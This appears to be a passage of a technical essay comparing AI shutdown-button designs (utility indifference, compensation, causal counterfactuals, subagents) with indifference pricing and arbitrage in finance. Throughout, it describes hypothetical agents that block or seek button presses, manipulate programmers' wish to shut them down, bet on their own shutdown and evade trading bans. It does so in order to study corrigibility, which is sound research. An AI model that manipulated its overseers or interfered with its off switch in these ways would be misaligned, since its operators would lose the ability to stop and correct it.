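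An indifference price still exists when the trader has influence, but it measures something different. Kühn and Kraft's *Large Traders and Illiquid Options* (2010) uses the usual definition for a seller with exponential utility whose holdings affect the share's growth rate. She could replicate the option at the standard cost, but she prefers not to. If her purchases depress the share's growth, for instance, she may hedge only 80% of the option. Her influence makes the hedge lose money but also lowers the payoff she owes, and because 20% of the option is unhedged, she gains overall.

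As she sells more options, her price per option falls towards the lowest amount the option could pay, which is zero for ordinary calls and puts. By contrast, the seller of the $10 claim, who had no influence over it, wanted more per unit for a larger position because it carried more risk. Like the option seller's price, the compensated agent's valuation moves to an extreme. The more precisely the agent can link presses to bad outcomes, the closer v_N comes to the best outcome available, however unlikely that outcome is.

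Traders also have such influence in real markets. Using records of individual trading accounts, Jarrow, Fung and Tsai find in *An empirical investigation of large trader market manipulation in derivatives markets* that large traders' option positions affect the price of the underlying asset, and that these traders earn abnormally high returns on options and futures. Sometimes one party completely controls the event that triggers a derivative's payout. A credit default swap pays out if a company defaults on its debts, and Hovnanian took part in a deal designed to produce a large payout on swaps that covered its own debt, which led to a lawsuit. BloombergQuint's *when cleverness becomes manipulation* describes such a swap as "a derivative that pays off $100 if the company wants it to".

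Horst and Naujokat find several ways to weaken the incentive. If nine traders shared the 1,000 contracts equally, they would buy only 100 shares in total, because each would bear the cost of trades that mostly benefited the others. Delivering shares instead of cash removes the incentive in their model, because the trader then has to sell the shares she receives, and the sale undoes the price rise. Share delivery does not prevent other kinds of manipulation, such as buying up so much of the supply that others cannot deliver. The compensated agent has no such sale to make later, so it keeps its gain from the arm.

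A trader can also manipulate a price without intending to. *Information-Neutral Hedging of Derivatives Under Market Impact and Manipulation Risk* (2026) gives the example of an option that becomes worthless if a share now at $100 reaches $105. A seller who follows the standard hedging formula buys shares as the price rises, and a large enough purchase can push the price to $105 and cancel her obligation. The paper proposes valuing the option from the viewpoint of an imaginary trader who knows everything the seller knows but is too small to move the price. It also removes the option's payoff from the seller's objective, so that she only minimises the cost of hedging. The paper describes these two steps as necessary but not sufficient to avoid market abuse.

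Repairs to the compensated agent follow a similar strategy. They replace the probabilities that the agent can influence with others that it cannot.

### Letting some presses fail

Armstrong's original method already stops the agent from profiting from the arm, because a random event decides whether a shutdown signal takes effect. Suppose the button's signal travels along a wire that fails at random one time in a hundred. After a press, the agent's compensation depends on what it would have received if the button had been pressed and the wire had failed. The arm presses the button only on tails, so that amount is 0. The agent then gets 10 on heads and 0 on tails, an average of 5, and has no reason to build the arm.

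The operators must accept some chance that the switch will fail, although that chance can be tiny. The agent must also have no influence over the wire. If it could make the wire fail exactly when its lottery ticket won, and pressed the button every time, it would regain its improbability drive. Even with a secure wire, the agent plans as if every signal will fail, which leads it to accept bad bets.

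### Fixed weights

Another approach does without compensation and gives the two cases fixed weights. In the version that Arbital's article discusses, the agent maximises

0.75 × E[U_N | not pressed; a] + 0.25 × E[U_S | pressed; a].

The agent acts as if the button always had a 25% chance of being pressed, so it has no reason to change the real probability. Its score also depends on how its shutdown goes. On the building site, the fast code would score 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 100 = −17.5 and the obedient code about 7.4, so the agent would write the obedient code.

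But the averages are still conditional on whether something presses the button, and the agent can still control what a press reveals about the world. Arbital's article gives the example of an asteroid that has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. Suppose a strike is worth −100 under both utility functions. If presses have nothing to do with the asteroid, the agent's score is −99. If the agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it exactly when the asteroid strikes, the asteroid misses in every case without a press, and the score rises to −25. The agent acts as if it had cut the chance of a strike to 25%, though the real chance is still 99%. It could likewise buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as if it had a 75% chance of winning.

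With fixed weights, the agent also plans without regard to the actual chance of a shutdown. It prepares as if that chance were one in four, even when its operators are almost certain to press the button or almost certain not to.

Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered making the weight match the real probability. The agent would look for a plan that is best for some weight q and that also makes the probability of a press equal to q. In the asteroid example, no such plan exists:

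1. With q at 10%, the best plan is to press the button if the asteroid strikes, which makes a strike seem only 10% likely.
2. That plan makes the real probability of a press 99%. With q at 99%, the best plan is to press the button if the asteroid misses, which makes a strike seem 1% likely.
3. That plan makes the real probability of a press 1%, and the best plan is once again to press the button if the asteroid strikes.

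### An imagined outside force

Olah and Taylor's actual proposal replaces the conditional averages with causal ones. As in causal indifference, an imagined outside force sets the button regardless of what else is happening. In the coin example, if the force holds the button up, the arm can't press it, and the coin still lands tails half the time. The agent expects 5 with or without the arm, so it will not use any resources to build one.

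A button that is still up usually means that nobody wants to press it. The force breaks this link in the imagined world, because it would hold the button up whatever people wanted. According to Arbital's article, an agent that ignores this link may give the real world a very low probability. One result is that the agent is again willing to accept bad bets.

The imagined world can also recreate the original shutdown problem. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the programmers will try to press the button. In the imagined world, the force holds the button up, so they find that it does not work and cut the power instead. The agent gets a utility of 10 if they never try and 0 if they do, so it expects 7. If it can talk them out of wanting a shutdown, and doing so lowers its utility by 1, it expects 9. It therefore manipulates them, which also makes them less likely to press the button in the real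 world, where it works.

The programmers could promise not to cut the power if the button failed, but the agent would have to believe them, and they would be foolish to keep that promise once the off switch had failed. The causal method removes the agent's interest in the button itself but not its interest in whether people want to stop it.

### An event that the agent cannot rig

Armstrong and O'Rourke's concert robot acts on the same kind of incentive when it hands out extra wristbands so that it can serve more drinks. Half of the guests are adults, and the robot correctly guesses from appearance whether a guest is an adult two times in three. It earns 149/300 of a point per guest if it judges by appearance and 99/100 if it gives everyone a wristband.

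Armstrong and O'Rourke's first remedy, the policy counterfactual, ignores the actual wristband. The reward depends instead on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had followed a fixed default policy of asking everyone for identification. Following this policy would be a bad idea, since the robot loses a point each time it asks, but it only has to calculate the result. Under the default, adults get wristbands and minors do not, and the robot cannot change a guest's age. The robot therefore gains a point for serving an adult and loses one for serving a minor. Judging by appearance earns it 1/6 of a point per guest, while giving everyone a wristband and a drink earns it nothing.

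The drawback is that real wristbands no longer control the robot. If a manager gave a wristband to a guest the robot thought was too young, the robot would treat it at most as evidence of the guest's age. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the method is unsuitable when people want the event to give them "actual control over the agent".

This is a serious loss for a shutdown button. Suppose the default policy is to do nothing, and the agent floods a basement while working. Somebody presses the button, but nobody would have pressed it if the agent had been idle, so the agent carries on. A default closer to the agent's real work would cover more of these cases, but the designers would have to specify in advance how the agent should behave, and they want a button partly because they may get that wrong.

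The causal counterfactual aims to restore control through the real event. It bases the reward on two other events that the agent cannot influence and cannot tell apart from the real event happening or not happening. At the concert, a human checks one guest in a hundred at random. The robot gains a point for serving a checked adult and loses one for serving a checked minor. Serving unchecked guests does not affect its score.

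At the bar, the robot usually doesn't know who has been checked, but it knows that any checked guest with a wristband is an adult, because the human would have removed a minor's. So it serves everyone with a wristband and nobody without one. Giving out extra wristbands earns it nothing, because only checked guests count, and a minor who is checked loses the wristband. Drinks earn the robot 1/200 of a point per guest whatever it does at the door, so only the penalties affect its choice there. Judging by appearance earns it 1/600 of a point overall, and giving everyone a wristband earns it zero.

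The two substitute events also have to be independent of the rewards they control; a fixed probability alone is not enough. If something pressed the button half the time but the agent could choose whether those presses fell on tails, v_N would still rise from 5 to 10.

Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that once the real event is certain regardless of what the agent does next, the agent pursues the goal attached to that event. Real wristbands therefore control the robot at the bar, and a real button press could control an agent in the same way. Its designers could install a hidden mechanism that very occasionally pushes the button down or holds it up at random, and make the agent's utility depend only on those occasions. The agent would obey every press because the mechanism might have caused it.

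The operators' control would then depend on the agent's ignorance. The theorem requires that the agent can never rule out both substitute events. If the robot saw that no human had checked a guest, it would have no reason to care whether that guest had a wristband. An agent that saw a programmer press the button would know that the hidden mechanism had not done it, and would have no reason to shut down.

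## Side bets and hedges on the shutdown event

Several of the designs so far leave the agent willing to accept bad bets. Such bets could become routine if other people traded contracts on its shutdown. Suppose that a contract pays $1 if somebody presses the button and nothing otherwise, that it trades at 50 cents, and that every dollar the agent holds adds 1 to U_N. As in the running example, the agent expects 10 from its work. If it sells 100 contracts, the results are:

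| | Nobody presses | Somebody presses |
|---|---|---|
| Money from the contracts | +$50 | −$50 |
| Agent's total utility | 60 | 60 |

After a press, the agent owes $100 and has collected only $50, but its compensation brings its total back up to 60. The agent therefore calculates that selling n contracts adds 0.5n at no cost, so it always has a reason to sell more. It would even sell them for a cent each, because it counts any positive price as a gain.

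The loss falls on the agent's operators. Compensation is a term in a utility function and cannot pay a creditor, so the $50 has to come from the money and equipment the agent controls. If the chance of a press is 50%, 50 cents is a fair price and the operators break even on average. If the chance is 90%, they lose an average of 40 cents per contract. Because they lose the money when they shut the agent down, they have a reason to keep running an agent they would otherwise stop, while the people who bought the contracts have a reason to want it shut down.

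The market also gives the agent a reason to alarm its programmers. Suppose that, at a cost of 1, it can alarm them enough that a press becomes 90% likely and the contracts trade at 90 cents. It then expects 9 from its work and 90 from selling 100 contracts, or 99 instead of 60. The agent still doesn't care about the probability of a press for its own sake, but it cares about the contract price, which depends on that probability.

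A bet can be just as bad when it has no connection with how the shutdown goes. In *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* (Audere, 2023), an agent that wants paperclips bets on whether somebody will press its button. The bet is sealed in a container and settled only when the container is opened, long after the button has stopped mattering. The agent would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, even if a press is almost certain.

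### What prices and probabilities must agree on

Investors also price claims with altered probabilities. In the first example, a share costs $100 today and will be worth $120 or $90 tomorrow. The pricing measure assigns a probability of one third to a rise, whatever the real chance. Yet nobody can make a riskless profit by trading with someone who uses that probability to set prices.

The reason is a result that *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing* describes as a pillar of modern mathematical finance. An arbitrage is a trade that costs nothing, cannot lose money and has some chance of making money. When there are finitely many possible outcomes, a market has no arbitrage exactly when it has a pricing measure equivalent to the real probabilities. Two sets of probabilities are equivalent if the same outcomes are impossible under both, even if the other outcomes have different probabilities.

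Suppose the share cost $90 today instead of $100. That price would equal the share's expected payoff only if the probability of a rise were zero, although the share might really rise. An investor could borrow $90 to buy the share, gaining $30 if it rose and losing nothing if it fell. At any price above $90 and below $120, the same trade would lose money if the share fell.

One half of the theorem is easy to prove. Under a pricing measure, every trade that costs nothing has an expected payoff of zero. If the measure gives positive weight to every possible outcome, a costless trade that sometimes gains and never loses would have a positive expected payoff, so no such trade can exist. The argument fails if a possible outcome has zero weight, because all the gains could occur in that outcome. *Martingale Pricing Theory in Discrete-Time and Discrete-Space Models* therefore requires every state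 price, today's price of a dollar in one particular outcome, to be strictly positive.

The compensated agent gives zero weight to the possibility that the shutdown button is pressed, although it can be. The agent therefore would not mind giving away a contract that pays out if the button is pressed, even though it could lose money on that trade and could not make any. If the contract trades elsewhere at 50 cents, a middleman can buy it from the agent for one cent, resell it, and keep 49 cents at no risk.

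An investor's altered probabilities come instead from how much an extra dollar would be worth to her in each outcome. Once she has traded as much as she wants to, the weight she gives an outcome is proportional to its real probability multiplied by that worth. An extra dollar is always worth something, so the weight is never zero, and it grows as she becomes poorer in that outcome. Suppose an investor with exponential utility and γ = 0.1 thinks a press has an even chance, and the contract trades at 60 cents. She sells about four contracts and stops, because by then a press would cost her enough to raise her weight on it to 0.6.

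The agent has no such stopping point. If it has a dollar less after a press, its compensation is a dollar higher, so an extra dollar in that case is worth nothing to it. Its weight on a press is the real probability multiplied by the value of that extra dollar, which is zero.

Investors can also disagree about the real probabilities. Anthropelos and Žitković (2008), in *On Agent’s Agreement and Partial-Equilibrium Pricing in Incomplete Markets*, study two people with exponential utility who negotiate over a claim. If their probabilities differ but are equivalent, and the ratio between them stays within bounds, the difference has the same effect as owning different assets. An investor who thinks a press is 90% likely trades like someone who thinks it is 50% likely but already stands to lose $5.88 if it happens and gain $16.09 if it doesn't. These amounts are −1/γ times the logarithm of the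 ratio between the two probabilities. (The paper prints the adjustment as γ times the logarithm, which has the wrong sign and scale.)

As the investor's probability of a press approaches zero, the imagined gain from a press grows without limit. The compensated agent therefore trades like someone who will become infinitely rich when the button is pressed and can promise to pay any sum on that day.

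Anthropelos and Žitković also prove that if the two people share the same probabilities and neither already holds an unhedgeable risk, no trade in any claim makes both of them better off at any price, even if one is much more risk-averse. Such people would not trade press contracts with each other, but the agent would sell as many as anyone wanted to buy.

### Disbelief without a false belief

An agent can behave as if an event were impossible while knowing its exact probability. Suppose an event Z has probability z, which the agent cannot influence. The agent receives a constant c if Z happens and an ordinary reward R if it does not. Its expected reward is

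zc + (1 − z) × E[R | not Z].

The agent can't change z or c, so it maximises E[R | not Z]. An agent convinced that Z is impossible would do the same. This is Theorem 13 of Armstrong and O'Rourke, who call the result effective disbelief. The agent ignores Z whatever the value of c.

They present effective disbelief as a useful tool. At the concert, where a human checks one guest in a hundred, the robot's reward could be zero for every unchecked guest. The robot would then behave as if the human checked everybody, and would judge ages as well as it can. But if side bets counted towards the same reward, the robot would also bet any amount, to win just a penny, that the human will check the next guest, and it would lose 99 times out of 100.

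With the shutdown button, the agent's total after a press still depends on how well the agent shuts down, and only the average is fixed in advance. The agent therefore ignores the possibility of a press beforehand but responds properly when one comes, whereas an agent that believed a press was impossible might not know what to do.

The agent makes these bad bets even though its beliefs are correct. It could truthfully report a 90% chance of a press and still sell the contract for a cent. A reader commenting on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* explains that the 2015 design produces this behaviour through the utility function, without changing the agent's beliefs. The reader counts bad bets as a loss of capability that a solution should avoid.

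The remedy would have to make the agent care about money after a press, which partial compensation does to some extent. If the agent bears 1% of the shutdown loss, U_S counts money, and a press has a 50% chance, the agent's lowest selling price rises from zero to about half a cent. Its weight on a press is now positive, so its altered probabilities are equivalent to the real ones. This equivalence rules out giving contracts away but not selling them at terrible odds, so the middleman can still buy at a cent and sell at 50 cents.

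### A bet on the wire

Armstrong's version of indifference, in which the shutdown signal travels along a wire that occasionally fails, still leads the agent to take bad gambles, as Soares and colleagues remark. Benja Fallenstein worked out which probabilities such an agent acts on. If q(A) is the altered probability of any outcome A,

q(A) = P(no press) × P(A | no press) + P(press) × P(A | press, signal fails).

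With an even chance of a press and a wire that fails one time in a hundred, this gives:

| Outcome | Real probability | Altered probability q |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Somebody presses, signal fails | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Somebody presses, signal arrives | 0.495 | 0 |

Fallenstein describes the change as deleting the probability that the signal arrives and adding it to the probability that the signal fails. The agent now gives a press its real probability, so it has nothing to gain by selling press contracts at 50 cents, but it will make bad bets on whether the wire carries the signal.

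In Fallenstein's example, the agent approaches a businessperson with an offer. The agent will make sure that the button goes down. If the signal arrives, the businessperson gets everything the agent owns. If the signal fails, the businessperson pays the agent ten times as much. Fallenstein sets the chance of failure at one in 10^100, but one in a hundred is small enough. If the agent owns $1 million, the businessperson expects a profit of

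0.99 × $1 million − 0.01 × $10 million = $890,000.

Under q, once a press is certain, the signal is also certain to fail, so the agent counts on winning $10 million, but in fact it almost always loses everything.

The bet also gives the agent a motive to press its own button, because the agent can win only if the button is pressed. The random event was supposed to remove that motive. Making the event a quantum measurement wouldn't help, since the agent doesn't have to influence the event to bet on it. Fallenstein also considered a variant that avoids conditioning on impossible events and found that it still gives the agent a reason to make the same deal.

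### The courier and the two kings

These bad bets are not peculiar to one design. Audere proves that no agent with consistent preferences can always satisfy both of the following conditions:

- **Sane pure bets:** if two actions make a press equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- **Weak indifference:** if one action has a higher expected utility than another both when somebody presses the button and when nobody does, the agent prefers it.

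Weak indifference expresses the idea that the agent should not pay to change the probability of a press.

The proof uses a story about a war between Northland and Southland. The agent wants to profit from a bet on the winner, but its designers want it to be indifferent to who wins. A courier will carry the bet to one of the two countries, and he charges a fee of 0.1 if the bet is against the country he visits. He is also a persuasive pacifist who urges the king there to surrender, so the country he visits has only a 10% chance of winning.

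| Courier goes to | Bet is on | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Chance Northland wins | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Suppose the agent plans to send the courier to Northland with a bet on Northland.

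1. Betting on Southland instead raises the expected payoff from 0.1 to 0.8 without changing either country's chances, so sane pure bets requires the switch.
2. Sending that bet to Southland saves the fee whoever wins, so weak indifference requires the agent to redirect the courier.
3. Southland will now probably lose, so sane pure bets requires a bet on Northland.
4. Sending that bet to Northland saves the fee again, which brings the agent back to its original plan.

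Each of the two changes of destination saves 0.1 and loses 0.7 on average. Weak indifference does not account for this loss because it compares the actions separately for each winner and leaves out the courier's effect on who wins.

The compensated agent avoids the circle by making a bad bet. If a Southland victory represents a press of the shutdown button, the agent considers only the payoffs when Northland wins. It therefore sends the courier to Northland with a bet on Northland, an option it values at 1.0 but which is actually worth 0.1. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser takes one of the options worth 0.8 and violates weak indifference.

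The two conditions can conflict only if the agent's actions affect the probability of a press. If no action changed that probability, an action that did better both with and without a press would also have the higher expected utility. An investor betting on an event she cannot influence can therefore satisfy both conditions. Audere stresses in a reply to a reader that the conditions conflict in some situations, not necessarily in all.

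Another reader suggests that the agent could toss a coin between the two options worth 0.8. This gives each country an even chance, and the agent expects 0.8 whoever wins. No other option in the story beats the coin toss under either condition, so an agent that can randomise has a reasonable choice. But the two conditions still produce a circular ranking of the original four options, so the proof holds.

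A more serious reply is that designers perhaps shouldn't want sane pure bets at all. Suppose an AI that wants to raise human intelligence can either run careful studies with people's cooperation or release a virus that raises intelligence faster and also makes everyone love the AI. Either way, almost nobody will press the button. Sane pure bets then requires the AI to release the virus, because the condition depends only on how likely a press is, not on why people refrain from pressing. This is a good objection to the condition as a complete account of safe behaviour, but it doesn't justify staking a million dollars against a cent.

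One reader suggests dropping the symmetry between the two cases and having the agent care only about what happens while an "on switch" is on. That removes the circle, but Audere answers that such an agent would accept arbitrarily poor odds when betting that the switch will stay on. Audere recommends looking for agents that violate the conditions in clear, limited ways and whose possible losses have a known bound.

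### Selling the compensation

Once press contracts trade freely, an investor can replicate any promise to pay a fixed sum if the button is pressed, so her indifference price for the promise is its market price. Henderson and Hobson prove this for replicable claims in general. If the contract costs 50 cents, a promise of $10 on a press is worth $5 to her, whatever she thinks the chance of a press is.

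This is awkward for designers who try to compensate an agent with a fixed sum. Suppose they promise it $10 if somebody presses the button, to match the 10 it expects from its work. If it sells ten contracts for $5 in total, it will have 15 if nobody presses the button and 5 if somebody does. It has sold its compensation, so it again has a reason to stay switched on. If blocking the button cuts the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.1 at a cost of 1, as before, selling ten contracts and then blocking is worth 13.1, compared with 10 for doing neither.

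The agent can also trade in the other direction. If it buys one contract and then seeks a press, it expects 10.3. Companies face a similar problem when they pay executives in share options. An executive who could freely short the shares could cancel her exposure to the share price, and the options would no longer motivate her.

The compensation f prevents this because it rises by whatever the agent loses on its contracts after a press. At a given market price, the agent therefore gains nothing by blocking or seeking a press. But this adjustment also makes the agent willing to sell contracts without limit, leaving its operators to pay for the trades. If the compensation were fixed instead, the agent could make trades that end its indifference.

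### Bans and position limits

The simplest remedy is to forbid the agent to trade press contracts, much as companies forbid executives to trade their company's shares. That ban works partly because exchanges can record an executive's trades and she has a career to lose. The compensated agent counts the price of every contract it sells as pure gain, so it always has an incentive to evade the ban.

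The agent could find many of the same bets in ordinary business. Suppose a customer pays the agent $50 in advance for a year's work, and the agent agrees to pay the customer $100 if it stops early. The agent has in effect sold 100 press contracts at 50 cents each. A loan that falls due on shutdown or a lease with a penalty for leaving early works in the same way. Banning all such agreements would keep the agent out of most long-term work, while a narrower ban would leave it many ways to bet.

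A position limit, which caps the number of contracts the agent can have outstanding, at least limits the operators' losses. With a limit of ten contracts at 50 cents, they can lose no more than $5. A tight enough limit also removes the agent's motive to frighten people. Raising the price from 50 to 90 cents gains the agent 0.4 per contract but costs it 1 in total, so with a limit of two contracts it would gain only 0.8 and end up worse off.

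The agent will always sell up to the limit, so the operators have to treat the whole amount as at risk. They also have to count disguised contracts and any that the agent sells through other programs. A cap on the money the agent controls is easier to enforce. If buyers insist that it set aside the full $1 for every contract, an agent with $100 can sell 200 contracts at 50 cents or 101 at a cent. In either case, it loses the whole $100 after a press, but the buyers can't gain more than that. This is close to the bounded failure that Audere recommends.

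The design in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* might lead the AI itself to refuse such bets. It divides the AI into two subagents, each with a veto over every action. One plans as if an outside force had left the button unpressed, and the other as if that force had pressed it. The first subagent would sell contracts that pay out if the button is pressed, but the second would expect to have to pay and would veto the sale. The AI would then accept only bets on the button that lose money in neither case.

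The agent would also refuse sensible hedges. If its operators wanted insurance that paid out on a shutdown, the subagent that assumes the shutdown button won't be pressed would count only the premium and veto the purchase. The protection against bad bets works only if the other subagent values money. If that subagent cares only about shutting down, it has no reason to veto the sale of a million contracts.

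## A compensation set with an uncertain model

Every calculation so far has used the exact value of the agent's work. In practice, the designers and the agent would both have to estimate it. Fixed compensation can still work when the estimates are somewhat wrong, because the agent loses something by interfering with the button. The size of that loss determines how much error is tolerable.

### How wrong a fixed payment can be

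In the running example, any shutdown payoff between 7.75 and 10.25 keeps the agent from blocking or seeking a press.

To see where these limits come from, let N be the value of the work (10 in the example) and c the payment after a press. P is the probability of a press if the agent does nothing (0.5), δ is how far the agent can move that probability (0.4), and χ is the cost of moving it (1), which the agent bears only if nobody presses. Its three options are worth:

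- leaving the button alone: (1 − P)N + Pc
- blocking a press: (1 − P + δ)(N − χ) + (P − δ)c
- seeking a press: (1 − P − δ)(N − χ) + (P + δ)c

The first is at least as good as the other two when

N − χ(1 − P + δ)/δ ≤ c ≤ N + χ(1 − P − δ)/δ.

In the example, the range runs from 10 − 0.9/0.4 to 10 + 0.1/0.4. Its width is 2χ(1 − P)/δ, or 2.5, and is proportional to the cost of interfering. If interfering cost 0.01 instead of 1, the range would be only 0.025 wide.

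The range is also lopsided, because an agent that blocks the button usually bears the cost, while one that seeks a press usually avoids it. The designers can therefore underpay by 2.25 but overpay by only 0.25, and their best target is 9, the middle of the range. If their errors follow a normal distribution, they need a standard error of about 0.64 or less to land inside the range 95% of the time. If the cost were 0.01, they would need a standard error of about 0.0064 or less. A more capable agent can probably interfere at lower cost, so the margin is likely to be smallest for the agents that designers worry about most.

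### Pricing by the worst model

Economists distinguish risk, where an investor knows the probabilities, from model uncertainty (also called ambiguity), where the investor has several candidate sets of probabilities and no basis for weighting them. Under model uncertainty, robust indifference pricing values each position at the lowest expected utility that any candidate model gives it. The price then solves the same equation as before, with these worst-case values on both sides.

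Suppose a claim pays either $10 or nothing, no traded asset moves with it, and the investor has exponential utility with γ = 0.1. If she knows that the probability of a payoff is 0.5, she will buy the claim for at most $3.80 and sell it for at least $6.20. If she knows only that the probability is between 0.4 and 0.6, she assumes 0.4 when she buys and 0.6 when she sells, so these prices become $2.91 and $7.09, a pair that no single probability would give.

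Lowering her risk aversion closes only part of this gap. As γ approaches zero, her prices approach $4 and $6 instead of meeting at $5. Her prices per unit approach the same two values as the position shrinks. An agent compensated in utility is not averse to risk, but doubt about its model could still leave it with two prices.

Doubt can raise or lower a market price, depending on whether the doubter is a buyer or a seller. In *Ambiguity, Volatility, and Credit Risk*, Augustin and Izhakian (2017) study credit default swaps, where every buyer of protection has a seller. They find that a one-standard-deviation change in ambiguity is associated with a 6% fall in the price of protection, and infer that the marginal investor, who sets the price, is a net buyer.

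Trading can remove doubt. Suppose a claim pays $10 if a $100 share rises to $120 and nothing if it falls to $80. The investor is not averse to risk, but she puts the chance of a rise anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. By selling short a quarter of a share, she turns the claim into a certain $5, so she will pay up to $5 for it. If the rules forbid short selling, she will pay only up to the claim's worst average payoff, which is $4. A seller hedges by buying a quarter of a share, which the ban allows, so his lowest price is still $5.

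Yan, Liang and Yang (2015), in *Indifference Pricing and Hedging in a Multiple-Priors Model with Trading Constraints*, prove a continuous-time version of this. The buyer's price is never above the ordinary risk-neutral price, which is the expected discounted payoff under the pricing measure, and the seller's is never below it. The two prices are equal if the trading constraints or the model uncertainty disappear. The market has as many shares as sources of randomness. The investor knows the interest rate and the volatilities, and is unsure only of the growth rates, which lie within fixed bounds. Her prices don't depend on her risk aversion, because she is risk-averse about what she consumes over time but not about her final wealth.

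### Doubt and risk aversion

Jaimungal and Sigloch (2012), in *Incorporating risk and ambiguity aversion into a hybrid model of default*, account for aversion to both risk and ambiguity. As Yan and colleagues describe the method, the investor's utility of final wealth represents her aversion to risk. She chooses her trades against the worst of a set of models, with a penalty term in the calculation, and this represents her aversion to ambiguity. All the models must assign zero probability to the same events.

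Doubt about a model and risk aversion can be hard to tell apart from an investor's trades. Aboussalah (2026), in *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading*, studies an investor who takes seriously every model within a given distance of a reference model, in a one-period market with finitely many outcomes. If she has logarithmic utility and her doubt is moderate, she trades exactly like someone who trusts the reference model but is more risk-averse. On US share returns from 1926 to 2026, doubt that covers the 95% confidence interval for the average return has the same effect as raising her relative risk aversion from 1 to about 1.8. The equivalent level of risk aversion depends on the market, so doubt and risk aversion are not the same thing.

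The investor stops holding shares once she doubts her model enough that the models she finds plausible include a pricing measure, because under that model no risky holding earns more on average than cash. Aboussalah proves that this threshold is the same for every smooth, strictly increasing and strictly concave utility function. With the same ratio of average gain to volatility but only 18.66 years of data, the logarithmic investor would own no shares. Beyond the threshold, there is an interval of prices at which she has no reason to trade a claim that is not traded on the market.

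Extreme risk aversion, by contrast, pushes the seller's price toward the superreplication price, which is the lowest cost of a portfolio that covers the payoff in every possible outcome. In the four-outcome example, that price is $10, the most the claim can pay. The seller wanted $5.80, but he would want $9.08 with γ = 1 and $9.91 with γ = 10. In the limit, his price depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are.

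Blanchard and Carassus (2017), in *Convergence of utility indifference prices to the superreplication price*, prove that this also holds for a seller who judges by the worst of many models, even if the models disagree about what is possible. Models that differ about volatility can disagree in this way. For an ordinary utility function, apart from technical conditions, their theorem assumes the following:

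1. Trading takes place on finitely many dates, and any plausible model of one period can follow any plausible model of the period before.
2. No costless trade can gain under one model without risking a loss under some model.
3. Price changes have finite moments of every order under all the models. Every position also has a model that gives it a real chance of a real loss, and these minimum losses are rarely close to zero.
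4. The payoff is never negative, and at least one model gives it some chance of being positive.
5. The utility function applies to positive wealth and is smooth, increasing and concave. Absolute risk aversion grows without limit at every level of wealth.

If the payoff is also bounded, the buyer's price falls to the subreplication price, which is the most she can pay and still be fully hedged. For the $10 claim, the subreplication price is zero. Blanchard and Carassus note that in some incomplete markets, the superreplication price of a call option is as high as the share price.

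### An agent with two models of its work

The next calculation applies worst-case valuation to the shutdown button. It follows from the definitions and does not come from a published source. Suppose the agent's work is worth 8 under one model and 12 under another, and the agent receives 10 for certain if somebody presses the button. The probabilities and the amount the agent loses by interfering are as before.

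| Action | Work worth 8 | Work worth 12 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| Blocks the press | 7.3 | 10.9 | 7.3 |
| Seeks the press | 9.7 | 10.1 | 9.7 |

An agent that judges by the worst case tries to get its shutdown button pressed, because the compensation for shutdown is certain and the value of its work is not. Aboussalah's investor moves to cash for a similar reason, and shutdown is this agent's equivalent of cash. If instead its work were worth a certain 10 and shutdown were worth either 7 or 13, the agent would block the button to raise its worst case from 8.5 to 8.8. Caution about models therefore doesn't keep an agent from interfering with its button.

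An agent that gives the two models equal weight expects its work to be worth 10, so it leaves the button alone. It would start trying to get the button pressed if it gave the lower figure a weight above about 56%.

Another kind of agent interferes only if both models favour interfering. Seeking a press is better than doing nothing only if the work is worth 8, and blocking is worse under both models, so this agent also leaves the button alone. It has incomplete preferences, since it ranks neither seeking a press nor doing nothing above the other. The three rules tolerate different payments:

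| How the agent treats the two models | Payments that keep it from interfering |
|---|---|
| Weights them equally | 7.75 to 10.25 |
| Judges by the worst case | 5.75 to 8.25 |
| Interferes only if both agree | 5.75 to 12.25 |

Uncertainty widens the range for the third agent, which makes its rule attractive, but the rule works only if the agent treats leaving the button alone as the default. If both models put the value of the work below 9.75, a payment of 10 would still make the agent try to get the button pressed.

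If the designers don't know which of the two models the agent will come to believe, no fixed payment is safe, because the safe range for work worth 8 ends at 8.25 and the range for work worth 12 begins at 9.75. A payment can be safe under both models only if the values they assign to the work differ by no more than 2.5.

Setting the compensation high enough to cover every model doesn't help either. A seller can safely charge the superreplication price because being overpaid never hurts her, but overcompensating an agent gives it a reason to seek shutdown. An agent that receives 12 for giving up work it values at 8 expects 11.5 from trying to get the button pressed and 10 from leaving it alone.

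### Paying model by model

The designers could instead make the payment after a press depend on which model is true. An agent that left the button alone would receive 8 if its work was worth 8, and 12 if it was worth 12. An agent that interfered would receive 7 or 11, respectively. Under each model, the agent would then get the same amount with or without a press, and it would get 1 more by leaving the button alone than by interfering. All three kinds of agent would therefore leave it alone, even if the models also disagreed about how likely a press is.

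The payment is hard to calculate because it depends on a fact that may not have been observed. Shutting the agent down stops the work and removes the best chance of finding out what the work was worth. A utility function can refer to unobserved facts, but a reward used to train an agent has to be calculated from something observable.

When an agent has a single model, Armstrong and O'Rourke handle an unobserved event by replacing it with its probability given what the agent has seen, so an unseen toss of a fair coin counts as half heads. With equal weights on the two models, the payment would become a certain 10, which suits the agent that averages the models. The worst-case agent has no such weights, and a certain 10 would make it seek the press again.

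Compensating an agent case by case also requires that each case could happen without a press. For the agent that can build an arm to press the button whenever a coin lands tails, separate compensation for tails would remove the reason to build the arm, because shutdown after tails would be worth only what tails is worth without a press. But if the arm never fails, tails without a press has probability zero, so calculating its average value would mean dividing zero by zero.

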